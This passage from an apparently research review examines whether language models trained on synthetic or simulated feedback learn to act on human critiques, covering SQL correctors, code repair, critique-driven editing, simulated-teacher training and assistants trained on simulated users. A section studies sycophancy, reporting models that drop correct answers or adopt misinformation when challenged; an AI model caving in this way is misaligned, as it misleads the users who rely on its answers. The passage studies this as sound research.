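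| Synthetic examples, then human ones | 19.81% | 41.17% |

The synthetic examples raised accuracy with human comments by 6.2 points, which is probably too much to be chance. Whether this was transfer depends on a missing figure, the percentage of queries that a corrector trained on the human examples would have fixed with the comments removed. Comments added 21.4 points with the synthetic examples and 35.01 minus the missing figure without them. The gain from comments therefore grew only if the missing figure is more than 13.65.

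In the 2020 study, taking the parser's second choice of query, which requires no training, fixed 11.85% of the incorrect queries, and a trained corrector would probably do better. However, the model that never saw comments reached 19.81%, and adding human examples to the synthetic ones accounted for less than a point of that. Training on artificial mistakes evidently taught it a good deal about repairing queries without comments.

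Some of the corrector's remaining failures came from the way people phrase things. One annotator wrote that the players had to be left-handed. The right correction was a condition on the "hand" column, but the corrector added one on the date of birth. Templates copy column names into the comment, so they give the corrector little practice at matching a person's words to the right column.

### A simulator trained on people's comments

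Yan and colleagues tried to make synthetic comments sound more like people's. For their simulator, they trained a version of T5, an older language model, on the human comments in SPLASH. The model is given the question, the wrong query and a template comment describing the correction, and it learns to produce the comment the annotator wrote.

In one example, the question was how many dogs had any treatment, but the parser counted the rows in a table of breeds. The template comment names the right table and specifies counting different dogs rather than rows. The human comment names only the table. The simulator's comment is conversational, like a person's, but includes both corrections. A corrector trained on such comments gets less practice at filling in what people leave out.

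To choose between simulator designs, the researchers built a program that scores how well a comment matches the intended correction. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.19, though two standard measures did worse, at 0.03 and 0.08. The program could tell real comments from ones with the wrong table or column names much more reliably.

The main experiment used a newer parser, EditSQL, whose mistakes differ from those in SPLASH. Yan and colleagues collected its mistakes on training questions and used the simulator to generate comments on them, which gave about 2,400 examples. They trained a corrector on these and the 6,829 human examples. For comparison, they trained a second on the human examples alone and a third with template comments in place of the simulated ones.

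| Test | Human comments only | With templates added | With simulated comments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct's mistakes, fixed | 31.15% | 31.15% | 33.10% |
| Seq2Struct's mistakes, Progress | 38.26 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| EditSQL's mistakes, fixed | 25.70% | 25.70% | 29.22% |
| EditSQL's mistakes, Progress | 23.23 | 15.68 | 23.99 |
| EditSQL's mistakes, made worse | 23.23% | 26.05% | 19.71% |

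Progress gives credit for partial repairs. If a draft needs e edits and its revision still needs e′, the score for that draft is

(e − e′) / e,

and Progress is the average, in percent. A full repair scores 1, but a revision that turns one error into four scores −3, so a few badly damaged queries can lower the average a lot.

Adding the template comments left the number of full repairs unchanged on both tests and cut Progress on EditSQL's mistakes by about a third. The size of that cut is uncertain because the paper's table gives the first corrector the same value, 23.23, for Progress and for the share of queries it made worse, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Yan and colleagues suspect that the corrector became worse at understanding people because the template comments were phrased differently from real users' comments.

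They also report that simulated comments improved the partial measures for EditSQL by 5 to 8%. The table shows gains of that size only over the corrector trained on templates. Compared with human comments alone, the gains are 0.8 to 3.5 points.

### How strong the evidence is

With simulated comments added to its training data, the corrector fixed 288 of Seq2Struct's 870 incorrect queries instead of 271. The paper doesn't state the size of the EditSQL test set, but the percentages fit 284 queries, with 83 fixed instead of 73. The combined accuracy of the parser and corrector also rose by 10 questions, from 75.14% to 76.11% of 1,034, which is consistent with this. The public release of the data, MSR-LIT's *SPLASH*, contains only 179 EditSQL examples, too few to produce these percentages. NL-EDIT describes a later set of 330, which Yan and colleagues probably reduced to 284 by removing some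 kinds of error.

If the two correctors' results were independent, the margin of error would be about 7.3 points on the 3.5-point gain for EditSQL and 4.4 points on the 2-point gain for Seq2Struct. The real margins are probably narrower because both correctors revised the same queries. But the EditSQL gain would be statistically significant only if the new corrector failed on no more than five of the 73 queries that the old one fixed, and two separately trained models could easily disagree more than that.

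The evidence looks stronger when the two tests are combined. The new corrector fixed 371 queries and the old one fixed 344. This difference would be statistically significant even if the new corrector failed on about 74 of the queries the old one fixed, so simulated comments probably helped a little. But many of the examples share the same wrong query, and Yan and colleagues trained each corrector only once, so luck in training could also explain a gain of this size.

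Yan and colleagues think the gain came from simulated examples helping the corrector fit EditSQL's typical errors. That would make it better at revising whatever the comments say. They didn't test the correctors without comments, so it is unclear whether the corrector also got better at using them.

The corrector trained with templates saw the same EditSQL mistakes and corrections as the one trained with human-sounding comments, and only the comments differed. It fixed no more queries than the corrector trained on human comments alone, though it should have if practice on the mistakes were enough. This suggests that the human-sounding comments helped the other corrector learn to interpret human comments, which would be transfer. The evidence is weak because the comparison rests on the same 10 and 17 extra repairs.

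The test comments were also clearer than people's comments usually are. Before training and testing, Yan and colleagues removed examples that required adding or deleting a whole subquery (a query nested inside another or combined with it), because they found people's comments on these very noisy. This removed 92 of the 962 test examples. In one error they describe, the parser should have excluded every studio that had made a film with a certain director, and the annotator commented only "don't repeat". A simulator that sees the correct query wouldn't write that, so simulated and human comments probably differ most on the removed examples.

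Yan and colleagues' results for templates seem to contradict NL-EDIT, where templates helped. The amount of data could explain the difference, since NL-EDIT used about twenty times as many synthetic examples. The order of training could also explain it. NL-EDIT's corrector was trained on human comments last, which let it adjust to how people write, while Yan and colleagues appear to have trained on synthetic and human feedback together.

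### When human comments are scarce

Yan and colleagues also tested how few human comments their method needs. They trained a simulator on 5%, 10% or 20% of the human comments in SPLASH and used it to write comments for the remaining drafts. In each case, the resulting corrector did about as well as one trained on all the human comments, and it did somewhat better with 20% than with 5%.

Templates helped in this setting too, though less than simulated comments did. A corrector trained on only a few hundred human comments can apparently still learn from templates what kinds of correction people ask for. One trained on thousands has already learned this, and the templates' unnatural wording may do more harm than good.

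Writing a twentieth of SPLASH's original comments would have taken about 27 hours, compared with 540 for all of them, so the saving could be large. But the simulator also needs the correct query to produce a useful comment, and people had already written all of those queries for Spider, the public collection of questions behind SPLASH. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to tasks such as story writing, where there is no formal description of the right answer, would take considerable work.

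No corrector was trained on synthetic comments alone. Those trained on template comments were also trained on at least 5% of the human comments, and the simulator had itself been trained on human comments. The simulator was also a separate model with access to the correct query, so the result is only weak evidence about a corrector trained on its own critiques of its own drafts. Those critiques would be written without the correct query and would not imitate the annotators' style.

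Researchers have kept building correctors for this dataset, including the one in *Correcting Semantic Parses with Natural Language through Dynamic Schema Encoding* (2023). A limited search found no repeat of Yan and colleagues' experiment with a large modern model. The result could be different with such a model, because it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing and may not need practice with the annotators' phrasing. NL-EDIT also found that better parsers leave mistakes that are harder to correct. Its corrector fixed 41.1% of Seq2Struct's errors but only 21.3% of the errors made by RAT-SQL, the strongest parser it tested, although the comments were about the same length for both.

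### Human and model comments on code

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) found that human comments led to much better results than comments from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. However, their method, imitation learning from language feedback, uses comments only to produce training examples, and the final model never reads the comments themselves.

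The experiment started with CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a small model for writing programs, and MBPP, a set of 974 simple Python tasks. CodeGen wrote 30 programs for each task, and on 321 tasks all 30 failed. For each of these tasks, annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to repair, commented on it and repaired it with as few changes as possible. One program was meant to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The comment pointed out that it added up the three smallest numbers of any kind, and that it had to ignore zero and negative numbers.

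The researchers then trained two copies of CodeGen. The first was a corrector, which learned from 44 examples with the loss

−log p(y′ | x, y, f),

where people had written both the comment f and the repaired program y′. The researchers gave it human comments on failed programs for another 128 tasks, and it produced at least one working repair for 78 of them. The second copy learned to write those 78 programs from the task alone, with the loss

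−log p(y′ | x).

It saw no drafts or comments, either in training or when the researchers tested it on 100 other tasks.

For the comparison, InstructGPT replaced both the people and the corrector. After seeing one or two worked examples, it commented on the failed programs and repaired them. Another copy of CodeGen then learned to write the repaired programs. The next table shows how often a single program passed all the tests, and how often at least one of ten did.

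| Programs used to train the final model | One program | Ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| People's repairs | 33% | 68% |
| The corrector's repairs, from human comments | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, one worked example | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, two worked examples | 25% | 59% |

The final model scored 11 to 17 points higher on a single attempt with human comments than with InstructGPT's comments and repairs. With only 100 test tasks, the margin of error on the smaller gap is about 13 points by a cautious calculation, but it should be lower because the comparison used the same tasks and 30 attempts at each.

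It's hard to attribute this gap to the comments, because the repairs also came from different sources. Both methods kept only repairs that passed the tests, yet training on InstructGPT's repairs left CodeGen slightly worse than no training. The same happened with the reference solutions, which are correct and involve no feedback. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen assigned a low probability to more of the reference solutions, and they suspect this made them harder to learn from. InstructGPT's repairs may have had the same drawback, whereas people had edited CodeGen's own programs as little as possible. Giving InstructGPT's comments to the trained corrector would have separated the effect of the comments from that of the repairs, but the researchers didn't report doing so.

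More comments from InstructGPT improved the final model only modestly. Even with InstructGPT's comments on up to 200 tasks, it did worse than with human comments. The researchers count 122 human comments, but this excludes the 50 tasks where the corrector produced no working repair, so people actually commented on about 172. On average, each example took 27 minutes and cost $23, including the person's own repair, so 172 would have taken about 77 hours and cost about $4,000.

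### What the two kinds of comment contained

Chen and colleagues read 50 comments from each source and recorded which faults each comment addressed. A comment could address several. The table leaves out a few categories where the two sources were similar.

| Content of the comment | People | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 30% | 46% |
| Formatting | 36% | 14% |
| Recursion | 4% | 14% |
| Missing step | 10% | 6% |
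| Unnecessary step | 0% | 12% |
| Nothing to fix | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

All the programs had failed their tests, so the comments that listed nothing to fix were wrong, including some that were just "Great job!" Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs and ran to 69 words on average, while InstructGPT's addressed 1.1 bugs and ran to 24 words. Models usually write more than people. The opposite was true here, probably because the annotators were paid and took their time, and InstructGPT was an early model.

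InstructGPT often repaired a program correctly even when its own comment was wrong. Training a corrector on such examples could teach it to discount comments.

The first stage of the study comes closer to the question of transfer, because its corrector reads human comments. Before training, CodeGen repaired 2.0% of the failed programs on a single attempt with the right comment and 0.4% with a comment meant for another program. After training on 44 human examples, it repaired 19% of the programs for the 128 tasks. That is a large rise for so little data, but the researchers didn't test the trained corrector without comments or with mismatched ones, so some of the rise may come from better revision rather than better use of comments. They also didn't train a corrector on InstructGPT's comments, though they could have tested one on the 128 human comments they already had with very little extra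 work.

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved. Later results from MINT and OpenAI's trained critic suggest that it has narrowed for comments on code. But those results are about the quality of the comments, and a more accurate critic could produce better training examples without teaching a corrector to understand people's less complete comments.

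### Training on human critiques and using a model's

Wang and colleagues test the opposite direction with HelpSteer3, their dataset of critiques and edits. They train a model on people's critiques and then give it critiques written by a model. They had to make the model's critiques resemble people's, which suggests that the two kinds aren't interchangeable and that the direction may matter.

The editor, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, learned from 14,461 answers that annotators had edited. Each answer had critiques from three to five people, and the researchers kept the three that agreed most about how helpful the answer was. They then dropped any critique not reflected in the editing annotator's summary of changes, so that the editor would learn to act on every critique it read.

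With this training alone, the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged even when the critiques named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suggest that copying is an easy way to lower the loss, because people's edits keep most of the original words. They fixed the problem with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits to both unchanged answers and edits by annotators who had ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Such edits had been common early in the project. Unlike a reward based only on the quality of the final answer, this one penalizes the editor for ignoring a critique.

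The model that wrote the critiques at test time was trained on human critiques of more than 80,000 answers, so it imitated the annotators, as Yan and colleagues' simulator did. It wrote ten critiques of each answer, and the editor received up to three that described a fault.

On Arena Hard, the benchmark of hard prompts, the system raised one strong model's score from 85.0 to 87.0 and the original Llama 3.3 70B's from 62.4 to 74.8. When an ordinary model revised the answers using the same critiques, the stronger model's score rose only to 85.4. Training on human critiques therefore added about 1.6 points, roughly the margin of error on either score. When the ordinary model also wrote the critiques, the score was 84.6, slightly below the 85.0 without revision.

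Wang and colleagues didn't run the trained editor with the ordinary model's critiques. They considered this impractical because those critiques were several times as long as the ones the editor was trained on and called for more detail. This suggests they expected distribution shift to cause problems when a corrector trained on human critiques is given a model's, but they didn't measure how much worse it would perform.

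Human annotators compared the strong model's own answers to 50 prompts with answers from a larger version of the system, which generates many drafts and critiques and selects from them. They preferred the system's answer on 16 prompts and the model's on 7, and rated 21 as ties. The researchers excluded the other 6. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The comparison also tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the editor's use of critiques contributed.

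The researchers also set aside 5% of their data for validation, or roughly 720 edited answers with their human critiques. A direct test of transfer could start with those drafts and critiques, which would save the cost of collecting new ones.

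## Does practice with a simulated teacher build a general skill of using feedback?

Wang and colleagues needed thousands of human critiques to train their editor, but two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 replace human critiques with a simulated teacher. The teacher sees the answer to a problem and gives hints to the student, the model being trained. Klissarov and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback, or RL²F. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Jonathan Cook and four colleagues call theirs social meta-learning. All five also worked on the RL²F paper, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

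The teacher can be a copy of the student. Its hints are useful because it sees the reference solution or software test results, which the student doesn't see. The student therefore earns more reward by using the hints than by ignoring them, an incentive that training on self-critiques lacks.

### How the training works

The student attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, the conversation ends and the student earns a reward. If it is wrong, the teacher writes a hint, under instructions not to give the answer away, and the student tries again. A student that runs out of turns earns nothing.

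Cook and colleagues allowed four attempts and discounted the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn. They ran eight conversations on each problem and compared each reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes what the student wrote more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose one conversation succeeds on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third, while five fail. If the successes earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.49 and the failures earn 0, A is about 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 for the successes and −0.7 for each failure.

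This formula rewards reaching the right answer soon, which a student can do through better first attempts or better retries as well as by using hints. It doesn't measure how the student used a hint.

### One conversation

Klissarov and colleagues print several conversations about HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems. One problem asks how a travelling wave behaves far from its origin. With ξ = x − t, the equation for the wave becomes

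−U′ + U²U′ = U″ − 1/ξ².

The student, Gemini 2.5 Flash trained with RL²F, first answered −1/ξ, a wave that decays to zero. The teacher said the student was wrong to conclude that the solution tends to zero. The student then proposed a constant, (√5 − 1)/2, and the teacher objected that the student had assumed a solution of the form a + b/ξ, which doesn't cover every case. On its third attempt, the student considered waves that level off at 1 and reached the accepted answer, 1 + 1/√ξ.

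The original Gemini 2.5 Flash also began with −1/ξ. It repeated this answer after each of two hints, the second time without reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues describe the difference as one of "in-context plasticity", the ability to change an answer in response to new information in the conversation.

The comparison favors the trained model, though, because the two versions received different hints. The original model's second hint was to cancel a leftover term, −2/ξ³, by adding something whose second derivative is 2/ξ³. This was a poor hint because the obvious candidate, 1/ξ, would have reduced the model's whole answer to zero. By contrast, the trained model's reasoning mentions a hint to reconsider waves that tend to 1, which is the leading term of the solution.

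Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaks by searching the teacher's messages for the answer and having a model judge whether each message revealed the solution. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases. At that rate, even ten hints on one problem would contain a leak only about 3% of the time, too rarely to explain the main results. But the 0.3% figure comes from their tests of untrained models, and a student trained to get as much as possible out of a teacher might be better at extracting the answer. A check for complete solutions could also miss a hint that gives away half of one.

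### What improved

Klissarov and colleagues trained two models on mathematics. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, practised on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. On 500 other problems from the collection, it did about as well on its first attempt as models trained in the ordinary way on single attempts, and its lead over them grew with each hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash practised on a harder private set. With hints, it did nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2.

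They then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a teacher still giving hints, on three kinds of task it hadn't practised: puzzles on coloured grids (ARC-AGI), competitive programming problems (Codeforces) and puzzles about language (Linguini).

| Task, with a teacher | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
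| Linguini | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

More practice at mathematics did not change the average, so the 7-point gain must come from practising in conversation. Two thirds of it comes from Linguini. The other two gains are 3 to 4 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

Another ten tasks had several turns but no teacher. They included Wordle, poker, mazes and film recommendation. The version trained with hints beat both the original model and the version trained on single attempts on seven tasks, by a wide margin on mazes (87.5 against 75.0 for the original model) and on a puzzle about sorting words into groups (72 against 53). Its score fell below the original model's on two tasks, from 21.33 to 18.67 on Aider, a test of code editing, and from 36.5 to 35.5 on a word-chaining game. Training on single attempts lowered the code-editing score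 further, to 12.15, so the drop there probably came from training on mathematics rather than from the hints.

Klissarov and colleagues report an average gain of nearly 5 points on these tasks. Their printed averages, 51.65 and 46.92, don't match the ten rows, which average 53.5 and 48.8, but the gap is the same. Mazes, word groups and a circuit puzzle account for more than four fifths of the gain. Scores rose much less on the tasks closest to serving a person, by 3.2 points for finding out what a user wants and 0.3 for film recommendations.

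### Hints or extra attempts

Neither paper reports how the trained student does when it can try again without a hint, which is a serious gap in the evidence. A problem counts as solved once any attempt is right, so extra attempts alone raise the score unless the model keeps giving the same answer. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did repeat its answer, and training that only stopped the repetition would look like better use of feedback. Earlier work got sizeable gains from practice in which the only feedback was "try again".

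In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could matter by running the same teacher-and-student procedure on thirteen open models, without training any of them. Each student had up to ten attempts. The next table gives the average rise from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Task | Retries only | Model's own feedback | Best teacher |
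|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced about half of the rise students achieved with their best teacher. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which favours pairings that did well by chance.

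Cupiał and colleagues also found that the choice of student explained at least 77% of the variation in these rises, and the choice of teacher at most 12%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the student's ability to act on feedback. I expect this is partly right, but the rises include the effect of retries, so a student that is merely good at second attempts also looks good at using feedback.

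There is some evidence that RL²F taught more than retrying. When Cupiał and colleagues let the teacher see the answer, success on Linguini after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, while the other tasks benefited much less. Linguini is also where Klissarov and colleagues' student improved most, as we would expect if the student had learned to use what the teacher knows. This evidence is weak because it compares two studies that used different models.

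### From hints on mathematics to other kinds of message

Cook and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they measured the student's loss on the correct answer after each hint. In a student trained on successful conversations, the loss fell as the conversation went on. In the original model, which also got hints, it showed no clear trend. A student that had only learned to vary its answers would be less likely to give the correct answer steadily higher probability. But ruling out a wrong answer also raises that probability, and the researchers didn't repeat the measurement with hints meant for other problems.

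The controls are also stricter. A comparison model made 32 single attempts at each problem in training, to match the computing used by eight conversations of four attempts each. It did about as well as the student on the first turn but fell behind on later turns. Training on conversations of up to four attempts still helped when the test allowed ten.

The skill of using feedback carried over from mathematics to programming and back. After training on 2,000 mathematics problems, Gemma 3 12B improved more on programming problems with feedback from a teacher who could see the test results. Better first attempts can't explain this gain, because the model solved programming problems on the first attempt no more often than before.

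A student trained with a stronger teacher did hardly better than one trained with a copy of itself, although stronger teachers gave more useful hints at test time. This is mildly encouraging for human critiques, since it suggests that the student doesn't need expert hints to learn. But the students all had the same model as their teacher in the test, so the result shows little about how well they would use feedback from an unfamiliar teacher.

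In the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, a simulated "lazy user" splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn. The messages supply facts the model needed from the start rather than criticism, much as a real user might mention only afterwards that a recipe should be vegan. Gemma 3 12B solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it saw them whole and 62.7% when they arrived in pieces. Training on single attempts raised the second figure to 63.7%. Training with hints raised it to 69.9%, with a margin of error of about 1 point, even though none of the training problems had missing information. That improvement closes only about a quarter of the original gap.

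Part of the difficulty is that models answer too early. To encourage questions, Cook and colleagues added a stage called Q-priming before reinforcement learning. When the student's attempt at turn t was wrong, they replaced it, with probability 0.75ᵗ, with a question that a copy of the student had written after seeing the solution. They then trained the student on these conversations. On the benchmark, it became more than five times as likely to ask for clarification. Asking questions could help more with people than with the simulated teacher, because a person may give only a two-word complaint, which often leaves the model needing more information.

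### Learning to write the hints

In a second version of RL²F, the student also learns to predict the teacher's hints, much as Hu and colleagues' models learned to write GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The student doesn't see the solution the teacher had when writing each hint, so it must work out what is wrong from the problem and the draft. At test time, the model writes a hint on its own answer and then revises the answer.

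The model that taught itself did better than one that received hints from a teacher with access to the solution. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that outside feedback during training prevents the loops that biased self-feedback often causes.

If a model's own hints help it more than hints from a teacher who knows the answer, then either the teacher's hints conveyed little of that knowledge, or the model's own hints were easier for it to use. Both seem plausible when the teacher has been told not to reveal the answer.

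The finding shows that feedback from outside can improve self-revision, but this report asks the reverse, whether training on a model's own feedback helps it act on human critiques. If predicting hints helps a model find more faults unaided, it will gain less from feedback unless its editing improves too. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) aims to remove the need for feedback by training a model to produce on its first attempt what it would have written after feedback.

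### What a cooperative teacher leaves out

Practice with a simulated teacher evidently changed which subjects and kinds of message the students could handle. But models wrote all the messages, both in training and in every test. Whether the skill extends to feedback from people depends on what the simulated teacher has in common with them.

Unlike much self-critique, the hints come from the other side of a conversation, where a person's comments would appear. The trained Gemini even calls the teacher "the user" in its reasoning. It has therefore practised responding to outside text, which models treat quite differently from their own.

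Otherwise, the simulated teacher communicates unusually well. It explains at length where people are often brief, it never becomes impatient, and its goal is exactly what the checking program tests for. Cook and colleagues note that their tasks have fixed goals, and they leave conversations in which the user's wishes change to later work. A student trained this way gets no practice with comments whose purpose is unclear, or with people who care about something no program can check.

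I think the largest omission is that the teacher speaks only after a wrong answer. The student never hears a complaint about an answer that was right. Suppose a share m of the complaints a model receives in use are mistaken. Let e be the share of wrong answers it fixes after a complaint, and d the share of right answers it gives up. Complaints raise its accuracy only if

(1 − m)e > md, or m < e/(e + d).

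In the simulated lessons, m is zero, so the condition holds however large d is, and the reward doesn't limit d. Kumar and colleagues' training, by contrast, heavily penalized a model for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Feedback can do more harm than good even when most of it is correct. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model gave up 22% to 32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the losses outweigh the gains once roughly one in five or six complaints is mistaken. Detailed critiques should fix far more answers than a bare verdict does, which would raise that threshold, but mistaken ones may also be more persuasive.

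In *Be My Tutor* (2026), models tutor each other during training, and misleading feedback turns some right answers into wrong ones. Tutors that the method's screening rule excludes caused this 2.4 times as often as those it admits.

### The worry about sycophancy

Klissarov and colleagues didn't test their concern that this training could encourage sycophancy, but there are reasons to take it seriously. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. The theorem doesn't cover the simulated teacher, but a similar condition seems to apply, because when the hints are nearly always sound, most rewarded revisions will agree with them. The tendency to give way to objections also exists before this training starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open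 Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages and looked at whether they dropped a stated answer when the user objected. This behavior was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with later training.

The closest controlled experiment is in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had two small models debate trivia questions and sorted the exchanges by whether the listener was right to change its answer. They then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 70B on cases where it should change its answer, cases where it should keep it, and an equal mix of both. For each version, they measured how often an opponent's logical argument led it to accept a false claim, and how its accuracy changed when a user asked whether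 it was sure.

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training the model only to accept correction made it much easier to mislead with an argument. It also made the model less likely to give in when someone merely expressed doubt, which I wouldn't have predicted. The simulated teacher's lessons resemble this training because the student is wrong whenever the teacher sends a message. If they have the same effect, a confident, detailed but mistaken critique is a greater risk than a vague "are you sure?"

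It may not hold. In the debates, the partner often named the right answer and the listener only had to adopt it. The simulated teacher withholds the answer, so the student has to work it out and gains nothing by merely agreeing. In another HardMath2 conversation, the teacher objected that a term in the student's equation shouldn't be there. The student first judged its equation correct, then rescaled the variables, derived the equation again and found that the teacher was right. We would want a model to treat criticism this way. But a student whose teacher is nearly always right soon has little reason to keep checking, since it loses nothing by agreeing at once.

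Reasoning before answering may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the balance between caving in and correcting a real mistake depends on how much a model can write before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons before it replies, so it may benefit from this.

Including some training conversations in which the other party is wrong looks like a straightforward remedy. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this. When a conversation contained a wrong solution, from the user or from the model's own earlier turns, the performance of strong models fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers didn't protect smaller models. Adding made-up mistakes to the training conversations improved their results in such conversations by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary training. Natasha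 Jaques worked on both this study and RL²F, but the models in this study received no corrective hints, so nobody seems to have checked whether one model can learn both to use good corrections and to resist wrong ones. The balanced training on debates suggests that it can.

### People in the teacher's place

Human teachers took part in both training and testing in at least one study, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024). People with no special expertise taught robots, most of them simulated, by typing messages such as "move a bit to the left", which Google's language model PaLM 2 turned into code. The researchers then trained the model on the saved conversations to predict both sides, including the person's next message, much as RL²F's second version predicts the teacher.

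On tasks outside the training data, people's success rate rose by 26.9%, and the average number of corrections they needed fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Some of this improvement could come from better code on the first try. But users' ratings of whether each reply responded properly to their latest message also improved. So practice with people's feedback can make a model easier for people to correct.

Liang and colleagues identified the users who taught most successfully and had the model act as if every user were one of them. This raised success on unseen tasks by 10.5% and helped all users, even though the top teachers had covered only 14% of the tasks. A model can apparently learn from the best teachers without getting worse with ordinary ones. However, both groups were people rather than simulated teachers, and the training data included everyone's messages.

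Training on simulated conversations instead, while keeping people in the test, would turn this into a test of the simulated teacher. A limited search found no study since March 2026 that does so, or that has people teach a model trained with RL²F or social meta-learning. The time required of people doesn't look prohibitive. In the robot study, the median turn took 56 seconds, most of it spent watching the robot. Teachers for Olympiad mathematics would be harder to find and take longer to respond, but a person who has the solution could write hints for programming exercises or language puzzles, and the same checking program could score the answers.

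## What happens when assistants trained on simulated users meet real people?

Unlike a simulated teacher, which has the answer, a simulated user has only a goal, such as a finished blog post, and produces the messages a person with that goal might type. Suh and colleagues trained assistants on simulated users and then had 283 people use them. Only the simulator changed between training runs, so the experiment shows how much the choice of simulator matters.

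### Four simulated users

All four simulators came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. Each received a short summary of what a real person had wanted from a conversation in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

The plain role-player was a model prompted to act as a user who makes vague early requests, puts in little effort and occasionally makes mistakes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had already used this prompt to train an assistant in *CollabLLM*. Another version began each conversation with the real person's first message and role-played from there. A further version added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos.

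To build the human-trained simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat. It learned to predict what a person would type next and when they would stop. Its conversations also began with a real first message.

The assistants started as copies of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. Each assistant talked with its simulator for up to five turns. Two larger models scored the assistant's responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, clarity and how well they met the user's goal, and the average score was the reward. The scoring models received the summary of the goal, but the assistant didn't. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

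The scoring rules cover whether a response addresses the user's request but give no separate score for acting on a comment, so a good draft could score fairly well even if the assistant ignored "make it shorter."

### What people preferred

Participants picked a topic from a list and wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on it. For at least five turns, they typed a message, read replies from two anonymous assistants and chose one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. Ties count as half a win.

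| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on human-trained simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on human-trained simulator, against trained on plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People detected no improvement in the assistant after it practiced with the simulated user, although its score with that simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The interval includes both a small benefit and a small loss.

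Participants often described the assistant trained on the human-trained simulator as personal and engaged, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the other assistant's thorough, polished drafts but often called them stiff and full of bullet points.

The comparison gives the human-trained simulator some advantage. Of the three assistants trained with role-players, people talked only to the one whose role-player invented its own opening messages. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator practised on real openings as well as more realistic follow-ups, and either difference could have produced the 57.3%.

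### All the assistants on WildBench

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes only the next reply in each conversation. Three models that were not used in the training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Practice partner | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
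|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Human-trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The human-trained simulator leads the plain role-player by 7.9 points, and real openings alone account for 3.0 of those points. If people's preferences follow the same pattern, a better role-player would have narrowed the gap in the user study without closing it. On WildBench, the assistant trained on the human-trained simulator still beat the best of the others in 58.5% of comparisons, with a margin of 2.8 points. A repeat of the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant produced the same order, so luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation.

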